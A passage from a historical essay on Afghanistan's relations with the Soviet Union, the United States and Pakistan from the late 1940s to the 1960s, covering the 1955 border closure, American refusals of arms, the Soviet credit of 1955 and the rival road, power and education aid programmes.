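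The Afghan government had already begun to buy fuel from the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Afghan-Soviet Trade Negotiations* (1950), it agreed in November 1947 to exchange about 5,500 tons of wool for a similar weight of Soviet petrol, and it made another such deal in August 1948. An Afghan trade mission went to Moscow in April 1950 and stayed until late July. The talks were slow, partly because the mission had to refer every question of price to the private firms in Afghanistan that would supply the wool and skins. If the stoppage did last three months, fuel was moving again by about the time the mission arrived, so the government was apparently trying to protect itself against another stoppage.

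Under the agreement of July 1950, the Soviet Union would supply oil, textiles and manufactured goods in return for Afghan wool and cotton. It would also build petrol stores, look for oil and gas in northern Afghanistan, and let Afghan goods cross Soviet territory free of charge. The Library of Congress' *Early Links with the Soviet Union* calls the agreement a watershed because it made it harder for Pakistan to disrupt the Afghan economy and balanced American involvement in the Helmand Valley. Soviet trade grew sharply afterwards, but in 1955, according to *Time*, 80 per cent of Afghanistan's external trade still went through the Khyber Pass.

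### The attack on the embassy

In late March 1955 Pakistan's government announced a plan to merge the four provinces of West Pakistan into one. The "One Unit" plan was mainly meant to stop the more populous East Bengal from dominating the country. It would abolish the North-West Frontier Province but leave the administration of the tribal territory unchanged. Pashtuns in Pakistan disagreed about the plan. Ghaffar Khan opposed it, but his brother, Dr Khan Sahib, became chief minister of the new province. British officials found that the tribesmen they spoke to favoured the merger because those tribesmen expected it to bring more economic aid.

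Daoud warned of "grave consequences". On 30 March a crowd in Kabul ransacked the Pakistani embassy, pulled down its flag and raised the flag of Pashtunistan. Crowds also demonstrated at the Pakistani consulates in Jalalabad and Kandahar. On 1 April a mob in Peshawar attacked the Afghan consulate in reprisal.

According to a CIA brief of 20 April 1955, foreign observers agreed that the Afghan government had inspired the riots, since there had been many signs of preparation. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Afghanistan* records the view of Angus Ward, the American ambassador in Kabul, that Daoud had taken the merger as a challenge to his prestige and felt compelled to make "a bold and dramatic gesture" or lose face.

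The gesture nearly backfired on Daoud. Tribesmen on both sides of the line began moving towards Kabul rather than Pakistan, reportedly hoping to loot the city. Pakistani officials suggested to the United States that Daoud and the whole royal family should be removed from power. The CIA expected the family to dismiss Daoud or at least restrain him.

### The closure

Pakistan closed its consulates in Afghanistan, told the Afghans to close theirs, and shut the Afghan trade agencies near the border. Accounts differ on the extent and timing of the blockade. Longeteig calls it partial, while Woldman writes that Pakistan closed the border to transit for six months. The Naval Institute's article says that Pakistan sealed the route in July for five months, which cannot be right, because the trade agencies reopened in September. Pakistan probably restricted trade from April and tightened the restrictions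 in the summer.

The closure held up oil, Pakistani cement and material for the Helmand Valley project. Pakistani customs officers stopped lorries full of grapes, peaches and pomegranates at the Khyber and told the drivers to wait for clearance from Karachi, and the fruit rotted. Afghanistan's main exports to the United States, including karakul and pistachios, normally took the same road. The Afghan government also stood to lose customs revenue. Prices in Afghanistan rose between May and October. A United Nations survey of Asian economies attributes the rise to the shortage of imported goods and a bad harvest.

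Daoud asked Iran and the United States to help open another route, through the Iranian port of Chabahar. Both replied that they could not, according to the Library of Congress' *Daoud as Prime Minister, 1953-63*. A road to the Iranian coast would have taken years to build, but the fruit had to move within weeks. In 1962 the CIA still thought a satisfactory Iranian route would be difficult, expensive and slow to develop.

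The United States also had a political reason to hold back. It was arming Pakistan as an ally, and a new route would have weakened Pakistan's leverage. A State Department telegram shows that American officials later proposed improving Afghan transit with a zone and warehouses in Karachi, a plan that still depended on Pakistan's consent. India prepared to fly goods between Amritsar and Kabul, but aircraft suited furs and fruit better than cement.

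Soviet railways already reached the Afghan border. In June 1955 the Soviet and Afghan governments renewed their 1950 transit agreement, this time for five years, and a new barter agreement followed. Naim said that if one door was "slammed shut" and another opened, Afghans would go through it.

Afghan trade did not return to its earlier pattern when the crisis ended. In November 1955, according to the CIA's *ONE Memorandum on Afghanistan* (1955), the Afghan government was moving to send most of its foreign trade, including its trade with the West, through the Soviet Union. By the start of 1957 the Soviet Union was buying almost 40 per cent of Afghan exports. The communist bloc as a whole had about 30 per cent of Afghan trade in the late 1950s and more than half by 1962.

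Pakistan had leverage because Afghan merchants had no other trade route. Closing the border gave the Afghan government a strong reason to find one, and only the Soviet Union could supply it in time. The Soviet government had to do little more than offer its railways. Afghan diplomats had been warning of this outcome for years in the hope of winning American support. Naim told Dulles that the blockade could only make Afghanistan dependent on the Soviet Union, against its wishes.

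It is less certain how much of the shift the blockade caused. In its November memorandum, the CIA attributed the growing Soviet ties to Afghanistan's estrangement from Pakistan and saw no deliberate decision to abandon neutrality. In a later memorandum, it instead stressed Daoud's belief that only the Soviet Union could give him aid on the scale he wanted and support over Pashtunistan. The blockade very likely sped up the process but cannot have started it, since the wool deals of 1947 and 1948 came before any fuel stoppage and Soviet credits began in 1954. Khristoforov, working from Russian archives, finds that Soviet-Afghan relations began to improve rapidly in the second half of 1955.

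### Mediation and the national assembly

Naim had asked for American help in settling the dispute as early as 3 April. In May the American ambassador told the king that the United States considered the Pashtun question an internal Pakistani matter, which shocked Naim and Daoud. Afghanistan and Pakistan then accepted mediation by a group of Arab states led by Saudi Arabia. The Saudi mediator, Prince Musaid, got the two sides to agree on ceremonies to restore the insulted flags, but on 28 June he announced that he had failed because they could not agree on reopening the consulates.

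Afghanistan and Pakistan reached a settlement in September. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Afghan ministers raised the Pakistani flag in Kabul and Jalalabad on 10 and 11 September, and a Pakistani minister raised the Afghan flag in Peshawar on the 12th. The consulates and trade agencies then reopened. The settlement did not resolve the Pashtunistan question, and the broadcasts and border raids resumed when the merged province of West Pakistan was formed on 14 October.

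The CIA believed that Pakistan had imposed the blockade partly to force Daoud out, but the blockade strengthened him. During the crisis he had mobilised the army and found it decrepit. In November he summoned a *loya jirga*, a national assembly that Afghan rulers called in times of crisis. Its members refused to recognise Pakistan's sovereignty over Pashtunistan, demanded a plebiscite there, and authorised Daoud to obtain arms from any source.

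On 27 November the king wrote to President Eisenhower asking for help to start direct talks with Pakistan. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan*, Pakistan's prime minister was unwilling because even unsuccessful talks might strengthen Daoud. He wanted the United States to state its position on the Durand Line first. Eisenhower's reply reached Kabul in mid-December, when the Soviet leaders were about to visit. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Afghanistan to the Department of State* records that an American diplomat warned Naim that the whole world would take an arms deal with the Soviet bloc as proof that Afghanistan was becoming a satellite. Naim replied that Pakistan had already drawn its sword, and asked whether anyone could deny Afghanistan the use of a "small knife".

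## American refusal and the Soviet offer, 1948-1956

By December 1955, Afghan ministers had spent eleven years asking the United States for arms. American officials had refused every time, but their reasons had changed. In the 1940s they saw no use for a better Afghan army. By 1954 they had chosen Pakistan as an ally, and they thought that arming Afghanistan would alarm the Soviet Union without being enough to stop it.

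### The first requests

Daoud's wartime request for a training mission never had much chance. According to Rouland, a colonel on the War Department's general staff wrote in June 1944 that the department was "unable to foresee any military benefits" to the United States from a more effective Afghan army.

Late in 1948 Zabuli, the minister of national economy, asked in Washington for American weapons. Daoud had prepared the request as minister of war, and the stated purpose of the weapons was to keep order among the tribes. In return, Zabuli offered help with the Truman administration's policy of containment, which meant stopping any further Soviet expansion. He said that an Afghan army "properly armed and convinced of U.S. backing" could delay a Soviet advance in the passes of the Hindu Kush. Three weeks later he conceded that the Soviet army would overrun Afghanistan in a war, but predicted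 that it could never pacify the country, because Afghans would fight on indefinitely as guerrillas.

He was right about the guerrillas, as the Soviet army found after 1979. But his argument was a weak case for arms in 1948, since he was in effect admitting that the weapons would not save his country. The phrase about American backing mattered more, because Afghan ministers wanted the United States to assure them of its support if the Soviet Union attacked, and it never did.

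In 1949 even buying arms became harder. While working on a general military aid programme, Congress removed a clause that would have let the government help other countries buy American arms at their own expense. Only countries named in the bill, or joined to the United States in a defence arrangement, would still qualify. McGhee (1949), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State*, called this "a serious blow" to relations with Afghanistan, India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. So part of the State Department wanted to keep such purchases possible, and Pakistan was at that point no better placed than Afghanistan.

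### The oil protest of 1952

In August 1952 the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Kabul protested against a plan for a French firm, working under the United Nations, to drill for oil in northern Afghanistan. France belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance. The Soviet government said that French drilling so near the border would endanger its security and break the 1931 treaty.

The Afghan government at first rejected the protest and looked to Washington. On 29 October Naim, who was then ambassador there, called on Acheson with Ludin and read him a long statement. According to a record in the Truman Library, they described the Soviet protest as a "logical consequence" of Afghanistan's strained relations with Pakistan. That autumn Acheson told his diplomats in Kabul to urge the Afghans to settle with Pakistan, and suggested they start by sending an ambassador to Karachi and toning down their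 propaganda. The embassy held the message back until a new American ambassador presented his credentials on 8 November.

The Afghan government cancelled the French project once it was clear that the United States would not raise its aid to make up for any lost Soviet trade. John Evarts Horner, the first secretary at the American embassy, had warned in October that the State Department "seriously underestimates" the pressure the Soviet Union could apply. He thought the department was also overlooking influential Afghans willing to come to terms with Moscow.

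### Pakistan becomes the ally

American planners had seen Pakistan's military value early. The country lay across the invasion routes from Russia to India, and its bases were closer to the Soviet heartland than any others the United States was likely to get. Leake finds that State Department officials proposed arms for Pakistan as early as February 1950, but many of their colleagues still considered India the key to American policy in Asia. India would not join any defence pact, while Pakistan's leaders were eager to join one.

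Under Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, the United States set out to build a "northern tier" of friendly states near the Soviet Union's southern border: Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Pakistan. Planners left Afghanistan out because they believed that nobody could defend its northern plains, that its economy and installations could not support a modern army, and that its politics were unstable. Pakistan joined two American-backed alliances, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization in September 1954 and the Baghdad Pact, later called CENTO, in 1955.

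When Vice President Richard Nixon visited Kabul in December 1953, Daoud and the king suggested an alliance of Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Turkey, similar to the Atlantic alliance. The United States would send its aid to the group as a whole, so that no member could use it to threaten another. The proposal was surprising from a neutral government, and it may have been meant mainly to keep American arms out of Pakistan's sole control. Pakistan's leaders took the opposite view.

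In March 1954 Eisenhower approved NSC 5409, a statement of American policy for the region by the National Security Council, the committee in which the president met his senior foreign-policy and defence officials. The text, printed by the Office of the Historian as *Draft Statement of Policy Proposed by the National Security Council*, gave Pakistan "special consideration" for free military aid. American diplomats were to discourage the Afghan claim to Pashtunistan and avoid raising Afghan hopes of arms. The council also decided, in effect, against a security guarantee. If Soviet forces openly attacked Afghanistan, the United States would protest through diplomatic channels and, if that failed, "decide in the light of the circumstances" what to do next.

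By the summer of 1954 Ludin, now ambassador in Washington, was asking about arms for Afghanistan alone, without any regional alliance. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State*, Byroade (1954) reported telling Ludin on 27 July that an American arms programme might provoke "a very strong Soviet reaction", with serious consequences for Afghanistan, and that money for the Middle East was short. He said it would be safer for Afghanistan to wait and receive arms as a member of a regional organisation strong enough for the Soviet Union to respect, though it should not yet join the existing pact between Turkey and Pakistan. He also hoped that Afghanistan and Pakistan would soon settle the Pashtun question.

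### The council meeting of 9 December 1954

Naim took up the question of arms with John Foster Dulles that autumn, while American intelligence officers were finishing an estimate of Afghanistan's prospects. The CIA's *The Outlook for Afghanistan* (1955) summarises their judgement that Afghanistan was "highly vulnerable to Soviet pressures" and that accepting Soviet aid was weakening its position as a buffer state. They warned that Afghan leaders might overrate both their own ability to curb Soviet subversion and the West's willingness to rescue them. But they did not expect the Soviet Union to gain control within the next few years.

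State Department staff responded by proposing to raise economic aid to $30 million a year. The National Security Council discussed the proposal on 9 December. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 228th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records that the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget wanted to keep aid small. Dulles said he did not advocate a substantial increase, even though his own department had proposed it. Eisenhower would have taken a chance on more aid if the Afghans had really wanted to be on the American side, but he suspected that they wanted "merely to play off" the two powers for their own advantage. Nixon was the most sympathetic. He pointed out that $30 million could have a disproportionate effect in such a small country, and he did not want to rule out the increase.

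Allen Dulles, the secretary of state's brother and the director of the CIA, said that Soviet leaders saw Afghanistan much as the United States saw Guatemala, where his agency had helped to overthrow a left-wing government six months earlier. He added that they could outbid the United States in any contest over aid. He recommended helping Afghanistan as subtly as possible, perhaps through another country or private organisations.

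The council removed the words "substantially increased" from the policy, so that it promised only "technical and economic assistance". Harold Stassen, the head of foreign aid, had already agreed with Dulles not to include a specific sum for Afghanistan in the next budget. Any money would come from the president's contingency fund.

The State Department's editors summarise the decision differently. They say the council concluded that a large increase "would create the danger of increased Soviet interest" and would do little to reconcile Afghanistan with Pakistan. Nobody quite says this in the longer record, although Allen Dulles comes close. The published text of that record omits some passages, which may have contained the argument. Fear of drawing in Moscow was probably a real reason for the decision, but thrift and doubts about Afghan motives are much better documented.

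A few days later, the State Department told its embassy in Kabul how to explain the answer Ludin had received. In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian as *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Afghanistan* (1954), Herbert Hoover Jr. wrote that the arms the United States could spare would not enable Afghanistan to resist an attack, and that they might cause trouble with the Soviet Union and strain the Afghan budget. American officials preferred to improve the roads to Pakistan and bring electricity to Jalalabad from a dam at Warsak, in Pakistan. Ludin did not like the idea, and Hoover admitted that there was no money for it yet.

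Hoover told the embassy to say that the United States was not setting political conditions for its help. In the same telegram he told the embassy, in confidence, that Washington would consider military aid once Afghanistan got on better with Pakistan and Iran. This condition amounted to a refusal, because American intelligence thought the chances of better relations with Pakistan were "poor", particularly while Daoud was in office, according to a passage of the October estimate reprinted by the State Department.

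### Soviet policy after Stalin

Stalin died in March 1953, and Daoud became prime minister that September. The new Soviet leaders were more willing than Stalin to court governments that were neither communist nor allied with the West. In Afghanistan they turned from making protests to offering credits. Khristoforov (2024), in *USSR and Afghanistan*, finds that they lent $5.6 million in 1954 at 3 per cent interest, when American loans cost between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent. The CIA counted more than $11 million in credits from the whole Soviet bloc by October 1954, and Czechoslovakia reportedly offered another $10 million the next year. Soviet officials also reportedly offered to take over and finish the Helmand Valley project.

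American policy gave the Soviets another reason to spend money in Kabul. Naim complained in 1954 that American military aid to Pakistan had "created an immediate Soviet reaction" and had become one of his country's chief difficulties. The CIA also saw Soviet interest in Afghanistan as part of an effort to counter Western gains elsewhere in the region.

Around the middle of 1955, the Afghan government also bought $3 million worth of Czechoslovak weapons for cash, and deliveries had begun by the end of November. The national assembly authorised Daoud to obtain arms from any source that November, months after the purchase.

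Some in the Afghan government, including Naim, disagreed with him about relations with the Soviet Union, according to Khristoforov, who adds that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers had to overcome difficulties in preparing the visit of December 1955. Khristoforov also says that Soviet agents got into the king's circle and the interior ministry during the 1950s and 1960s. He cites a Russian news website for that claim, so it is less reliable than his archival findings.

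### Khrushchev and Bulganin in Kabul

Nikita Khrushchev, the first secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, and Nikolai Bulganin, the prime minister, spent five days in Kabul and left on 19 December 1955. According to a list in the Afghan national archives that Khristoforov cites, they gave the king and Daoud a ZIS-110 limousine each, and Naim and the crown prince a smaller model. They also brought cameras, hunting guns, boxes of chocolates, and tape recorders with recordings of Russian music.

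The main offer was a $100 million credit on easy terms for power stations, factories, irrigation works, airports and a highway to the Soviet border. *Time* magazine put the Afghan government's entire budget at $25 million in 1956, so the credit equaled about four years' budgets. It was also about two and a half times as large as the American loans for the Helmand. Afghanistan would have to repay the Soviet money too, and *Time* estimated its debt to the Soviet Union at more than $120 million by the following summer.

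Khrushchev also took Afghanistan's side over Pashtunistan, saying that the Pashtuns should decide "by a free plebiscite" whether to stay in Pakistan, form their own state or join Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had almost nothing to lose by this, since Pakistan had already allied itself with the United States. The United States could not have taken the same position without losing Pakistan as an ally.

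The visitors extended the 1931 neutrality treaty by ten years, which let Daoud say that taking the money had not changed his foreign policy. They also promised military aid, which led to an arms agreement in August 1956. Afterwards the Politburo (the Soviet Communist Party's top policymaking committee, then called the Presidium) ordered officials to plan how to develop the relationship further.

Rouland quotes Khrushchev as later calling the spending "a drop in the ocean" compared with the cost of countering an American military base in Afghanistan. The American documents show no plan for such a base, and the United States had repeatedly refused to send even a training mission. But Soviet leaders had no access to those documents, and they could see American arms going to Pakistan. Khrushchev was also writing with hindsight and had an interest in making the aid look prudent.

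The council's caution in 1954 had therefore not kept the Soviet Union from offering aid. The Soviets outbid the United States, as Allen Dulles had said they could, but the United States had made little effort to compete.

### The American answer of 1956

The National Security Council discussed Afghanistan again on 17 May 1956. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 285th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Allen Dulles reported that several hundred Soviet technicians had recently received visas and that lorries full of small arms were crossing the border. The two governments had already assigned between $30 million and $60 million of the new credit to thirteen projects, though nobody knew how much they had spent.

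Few people at the meeting were hopeful. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the chance of keeping Afghanistan out of the Soviet orbit at less than even. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, thought nothing would help until Afghanistan settled its quarrel with Pakistan. Foster Dulles answered that the quarrel had lasted hundreds of years, so there was little point in waiting for it to end. He had also just heard from Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, who thought a coup in Kabul would be necessary and who would probably ask for American help with it.

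Eisenhower did not believe the United States could compete economically with the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. He put his hopes in nationalism and Islam, and wanted to warn the Afghans that they might become another Tibet, which communist China had occupied in 1950 and 1951.

The council revised NSC 5409 accordingly. The United States would pay for a limited number of projects that gave "immediately visible evidence" of American friendship, rather than try to match Soviet aid "in size and scope". Officials estimated the cost at up to $12 million a year in 1958 and 1959, and Eisenhower was reluctant to promise even that before he knew what the money was for. The revised policy also called for closer Afghan ties with Pakistan and other Muslim states friendly to the West.

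Aviation was the first opportunity, and the council had discussed whether Pan American or the Dutch airline KLM should give the West a foothold in Afghan air transport. Five weeks later, on 23 June, the American ambassador and Naim signed an agreement worth $14.5 million to build an international airport at Kandahar and bring in Pan American to train and assist an Afghan airline.

In *Roundtable Review 16-23* (McMahon, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Robert Rakove's history of American relations with Afghanistan, Carter Malkasian treats the 1956 paper as an effective statement of American policy until 1978. Under this policy, the United States would spend enough to help Afghanistan stay independent and would leave the arming of its forces to the Soviet Union.

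### The argument over a lost chance

Leon Poullada, an American diplomat, thought his government had wasted an opportunity. He wrote that it suffered from an "Afghan blind-spot" and that Afghanistan was always "mysteriously overlooked or deliberately ignored". If he was right, a timely arms deal might have kept the Soviet Union from becoming the Afghan army's supplier.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Daoud preferred American arms and turned to the Soviet bloc only after several refusals. The sums were small. His first purchase of Czechoslovak arms cost less than a tenth of what the United States lent for the Helmand Valley. Some officials saw the danger, including McGhee in 1949 and Horner in 1952. The Turkish ambassador in Kabul was still arguing in 1956 that Western military influence there depended on supplying some arms. Rakove also argues that successive American governments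 should have done more to build ties with Afghanistan.

Rouland replies that American officials had made a practical judgment about what they could achieve in the region, and were neither ignorant nor indifferent. The documents support him for 1954, when the council and the intelligence agencies discussed Afghanistan at length and foresaw much of what happened. They give more support to Poullada for the 1940s, when the War Department could think of no reason to take an interest in the country. Terry Anderson, in the roundtable with McMahon and colleagues, doubts that closer relations were ever realistic, given Afghanistan's location and frequent changes of government. The point about changes of government fits the 1970s better than the 1950s, since Daoud held office for ten years without interruption.

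Pakistan was a more serious obstacle. It would have objected fiercely to American arms for a neighbour that claimed much of its territory. An Afghan army with American tanks would have needed American ammunition and spare parts, which Pakistan could have stopped at the Khyber as it had stopped petrol and fruit. Daoud would have had to give up Pashtunistan to be sure of his supplies. Foster Dulles advised him to seek a political settlement of the dispute. Peter Tomsen, a former American diplomat, considers this advice insulting in his history of Afghanistan. *Messianic Terrorism, Tribal Conflicts* (2011), a review of Tomsen's book in The American Interest, argues that "perhaps Dulles's advice was better than it sounded", because the Pashtun policy later helped to bring Daoud down.

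The Soviet Union would also have responded to an American arms deal. It had objected to French oil drillers in 1952 and got its way, and it would hardly have ignored American officers training troops near its border. If Khrushchev really spent $100 million to forestall an imaginary American base, he would probably have offered more money or applied more pressure in response to a real American presence. Daoud also did not intend to exclude the Soviet Union. He wanted credits, trade and a route to foreign markets as well as weapons, and an American arms deal would have given him only the weapons.

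The argument that the United States missed a chance in Afghanistan is strongest for 1948 and 1949. The United States had not yet allied itself with Pakistan, Soviet dealings with Afghanistan were mostly trades of petrol for wool, and Zabuli said he wanted the weapons mainly for use against rebellious tribes. A modest arms sale then might have given the Afghan army a second supplier, though it would not have kept Soviet money out of the country. By the time Ludin asked again in 1954, arming Afghanistan would have put the new American alliance with Pakistan at risk.

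## Rival aid programmes at their height, 1954-1965

In October 1960 the journalist James Morris called Afghanistan "a museum, or laboratory, of economic aid", in an article that The Saturday Evening Post's *Dangerous Game in Afghanistan* revisits. The Soviet Union began its programme in 1954 with a bakery, and the United States responded in 1956 with an airport. By the mid-1960s the two countries were building different sections of the same ring of highways.

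### Bread and asphalt

The Soviet loans of 1954 paid for a flour mill, a mechanised bakery and two grain silos, at Kabul and Pul-i-Khumri. Hanifi (1962), in *United States-Soviet Union Economic Aid to Afghanistan*, explains that the Afghan government wanted more control over the grain supply and an easier way to feed the army, but he thought other projects would have done more for development. He lists two loans for that year, one of $3.5 million for these works and one of $5.6 million for the same works and for paving Kabul's streets. He probably counted some of the money twice, since Khristoforov finds only $5.6 million in the Russian archives.

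Most streets in Kabul were dirt until Soviet crews paved them, using their own graders and asphalt, according to *Afghanistan in the 20th Century*. The surface needed frequent repair, but ministers, officers and shopkeepers used these streets every day, while the American dams stood hundreds of miles away in the Helmand Valley. When Khrushchev and Bulganin visited in December 1955, they gave the city fifteen buses and a hundred-bed hospital. An Afghan foreign ministry official quoted by Hanifi was grateful for American help but said the Russians had done many of the things his government had asked the Americans to do.

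An agreement of 1 March 1956 set out how the Afghan government would use much of the new $100 million credit. The projects included two hydroelectric stations, three vehicle repair works, irrigation, a laboratory, a rebuilt airport at Kabul, a new one at Bagram and a highway across the Hindu Kush. These took a long time to carry out, and by August 1957 the government had reportedly used only about $10 million of the credit.

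### The Soviet roads

Soviet engineers cut a 2.4-kilometre tunnel under the Salang Pass to carry the highway from Kabul to the Soviet border. The tunnel was so high that drivers had to adjust their carburettors for the thin air. Schubert (1991), in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers and Afghanistan's Highways 1960-1967*, puts the cost at $42 million, or $400,000 a kilometre, so the sum must cover about 105 kilometres of road as well as the tunnel. He writes that the new route was 200 miles shorter, while Hanifi, writing before it opened, expected it to save 120 miles of very bad road and five or six hours. Alexei Kosygin opened the tunnel in September 1964, a month before he became Soviet prime minister. The Afghan planning ministry called it the fulfilment of an "old dream".

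In 1959 Soviet engineers began a second long road, from Kushka on the Soviet border through Herat to Kandahar. They laid it in concrete slabs on a badly prepared roadbed. Wilhelm Voelker, a German engineer who worked for the Americans, told Schubert that potholes soon appeared, and Colonel Harry Cameron of the US Army recalled that within months the slabs "were all tipping". Both men worked for the rival programme, so they had some reason to find fault. But Cameron also called the Soviet culverts, which workers assembled from ready-made concrete sections, "very clever, very well done".

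Even a bad road made a large difference where there had been only a track. According to a CIA memorandum of January 1973, the Soviet Union was responsible for about two-thirds of the 2,000 miles of road built or paved in Afghanistan since 1956. In 1970 lorries carried more than 250,000 tonnes of cargo over the roads linking Herat, Pul-i-Khumri and Mazar-i-Sharif with the Soviet railways.

### Power, water and an airfield

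Afghanistan's generating capacity rose from 18,000 kilowatts in 1956 to 209,000 in 1970, and the CIA attributed more than half of the increase to Soviet aid. Soviet engineers built hydroelectric plants on the Kabul River and the country's only sizeable transmission network, which carried the power to the capital. Khristoforov also lists a power station at Sarobi and a textile mill at Gulbahar as built with Soviet help. The CIA credits West Germany with hydroelectric works on the Kabul River and several textile plants, so his list may include some German projects.

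In Nangarhar, the province around Jalalabad in the east, the Soviets planned to irrigate 200,000 acres. By the end of 1972 the project had turned at least 60,000 acres of desert into farmland. A second scheme, the Sardeh dam, was meant to serve nearly 65,000 acres and four state farms, two of which were finished and grew mostly fruit. The state farms followed the Soviet model of agriculture, whereas the Americans had left the Helmand land to small farmers.

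Soviet engineers also built a military airfield at Bagram, north of Kabul. McMahon and colleagues record that the first jet landing in Afghanistan took place there, as a Soviet display of technology.

### American airports and a university

American officials chose aviation partly because it could help a landlocked country bypass its neighbours. When Pakistan closed the border in 1955, Afghan exporters had flown karakul pelts to Beirut. Hanifi puts American aid for civil aviation between 1956 and 1959 at $27.7 million. The money paid for the international airport at Kandahar, smaller airfields, radio and navigation equipment, and training. Pan American owned 49 per cent of Ariana, the Afghan airline, and twenty-five of its specialists helped to run it.

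The United States also put more into education than the Soviet Union did. Teachers College at Columbia University sent nine specialists to set up an Institute of Education and seventeen to improve English teaching. The University of Wyoming staffed a faculty of agriculture and engineering at Kabul University, aiming to hand every post to an Afghan by 1965, and took Afghan students at its campus in Laramie. These programmes were cheap; the Wyoming contract, for example, cost $1.1 million, about a third of the $3.1 million that the United States provided for a new campus and for equipping Habibia college.

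The campus also showed how slow American aid could be. Money was available in 1957, and an American firm won the design contract in January 1958, but it took nearly two years to deliver the plans.

### The American roads

The road programme had the same trouble. In August 1960 a team from the US Army Corps of Engineers inspected the planned highway from Kabul to Kandahar. According to Schubert, the design firm had been in Afghanistan for eighteen months with only two Americans there. It had plotted the route from aerial photographs but had not surveyed the ground. The American aid agency had also spent about $3 million on used machinery, much of it left over from the Second World War. Another contractor needed at least five months to find parts and repair the machinery, and the agency was paying that firm's costs in the meantime.

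The Corps took charge that November. Henry Byroade, who had explained to Ludin in 1954 why the United States refused to supply arms, was now the American ambassador in Kabul and had pressed for the change. He described Afghanistan as an "economic Korea", where the Soviet Union was testing whether the United States would commit its resources. But Washington had allotted only $17.7 million to a highway that it expected to cost about $40 million, so the contractors started at the two ends in the summer of 1961 and left the middle until more money came.

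Haste caused trouble on the shorter road from Kandahar to the Pakistani border at Spin Baldak. In November 1961, after 12 millimetres of rain, gypsum salts rose through 19 kilometres of the new roadbed, and the asphalt failed at one point. American inspectors concluded that thorough testing might have prevented the damage but would have cost too much and taken too long. Morrison-Knudsen and the Afghan ministers had reasoned similarly about soil surveys in the Helmand Valley.

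The king opened the Kabul-Kandahar highway on 13 July 1966. The drive, which had taken eleven hours in a dry summer and up to ten days in winter, now took six hours. About 1,600 Afghans and some 49 Americans worked on the road at any one time, and Afghans did all the driving, surveying and mechanical work. American aid also helped the Afghan army rebuild the road from Kabul to the Khyber Pass, which cut the journey from ten hours to three. In 1967 American contractors finished a road from Herat to Islam Qala, on the Iranian border.

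The American roads ran broadly east and west, towards Pakistan and Iran, while the Soviet roads ran north to the Soviet railways. Each superpower made it cheaper for Afghan merchants to trade through its own territory or that of its allies. The Afghan government had reason to want both sets of roads, because merchants with two routes were harder to blockade.

### Loans, grants and local costs

Soviet loan terms were clearly better than American ones. The Soviet credit of 1956 carried 2 per cent interest, and Afghanistan had thirty years to repay it, in twenty-two yearly instalments that began after eight years. It could pay in goods such as cotton and wool. American loans in the mid-1950s carried between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent interest, and the United States would not take Afghan produce in payment.

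According to the CIA, about three-quarters of American aid up to 1971 came as grants, and about half of the rest was repayable over thirty or forty years. The Soviet Union mostly lent. Hanifi writes that its only gifts were some hospitals and ceremonial presents, but this may be an overstatement, because the CIA's trade figures include other Soviet grants. He also suggests that Afghans preferred a "businesslike" loan to charity. He may be partly right, but his own figures show that by 1961 their government had accepted $102 million in American grants, as well as $40 million worth of wheat.

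Paying in goods had advantages for a country that was never sure of selling its wool and cotton in the West, where prices swung widely, but it also committed Afghan exports to one buyer for decades. The aid also changed the pattern of trade. Between 1960 and 1966, machinery and other goods for Soviet projects averaged $37 million a year, almost 80 per cent of Afghan imports from the Soviet Union. Afghan exports to the Soviet Union stayed at around $20 million.

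Afghans complained more about American delays than about American terms. Hanifi contrasts the months Americans spent planning their highways with the speed at which Soviet engineers got started. The Soviet programme as a whole, however, was evidently no quicker than the American one. By mid-1961 the American aid agencies had spent $59 million of the $115 million they had set aside for development projects over ten years. During the first Afghan development plan, from 1956 to 1961, the Soviet Union promised $250 million and Afghanistan used $94 million, though the two periods do not match exactly. The Soviet programme gained its reputation for speed from small, visible jobs in the capital.

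Every project also had costs that a foreign loan for machinery did not cover, such as wages, food and local materials. The United States met part of these costs by giving the Afghan government 151,000 tonnes of surplus wheat in the 1950s. The government sold the wheat for 220 million afghanis, which it spent on American-aided projects. It is less clear how the government paid the local costs of Soviet projects. Schubert writes that Soviet engineers used conscripted Afghan labourers instead of hiring construction firms, so Afghans contributed labour that is not counted in any table of aid. The Afghan government also paid for Soviet technicians, who numbered about 400 in 1956 and 1,800 at their peak in 1963. By the early 1970s the number had fallen to about 1,000, and they cost the government an estimated $8.5 million a year.

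### How Kabul bargained

The Afghan government generally placed American projects in the southern half of the country and Soviet projects in the northern half. CIA analysts thought it did so to avoid political difficulties. The Soviet Union had protested in 1952 against French oil drilling near its border, and it had less reason to object to American engineers in Kandahar.

The division was never strict, and both countries worked in Kabul. Soviet engineers built the road to Kandahar, in the American half, and the irrigation works in Nangarhar, next to Pakistan. The Americans built airfields at Kunduz and Herat, in the Soviet half. *Afghanistan in the 20th Century* explains the locations differently. In this account, the king gave different border districts to different countries, with Americans in Helmand, West Germans in Paktia and Soviet advisers in Nangarhar, so that the Pashtuns across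 the Durand Line would see how well their kinsmen lived. The locations fit this explanation, but the work in Helmand began in 1946, before Pakistan existed, so the king can at most have built on an existing project there.

The government's other method was to accept an offer from one side and wait for the other to match it. Each superpower tended to explain its spending by pointing to its rival. CIA analysts held that American aid in the early 1950s had drawn in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, and Schubert writes that Soviet dams, silos and highways then drew in the Americans. American development aid increased after Eisenhower visited Kabul in December 1959. In August 1960 officials in Washington met as an "Afghanistan Action Group" to work out a new position on aid, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Efforts to Help Resolve the “Pushtunistan” Dispute Between Afghanistan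 and Pakistan*.

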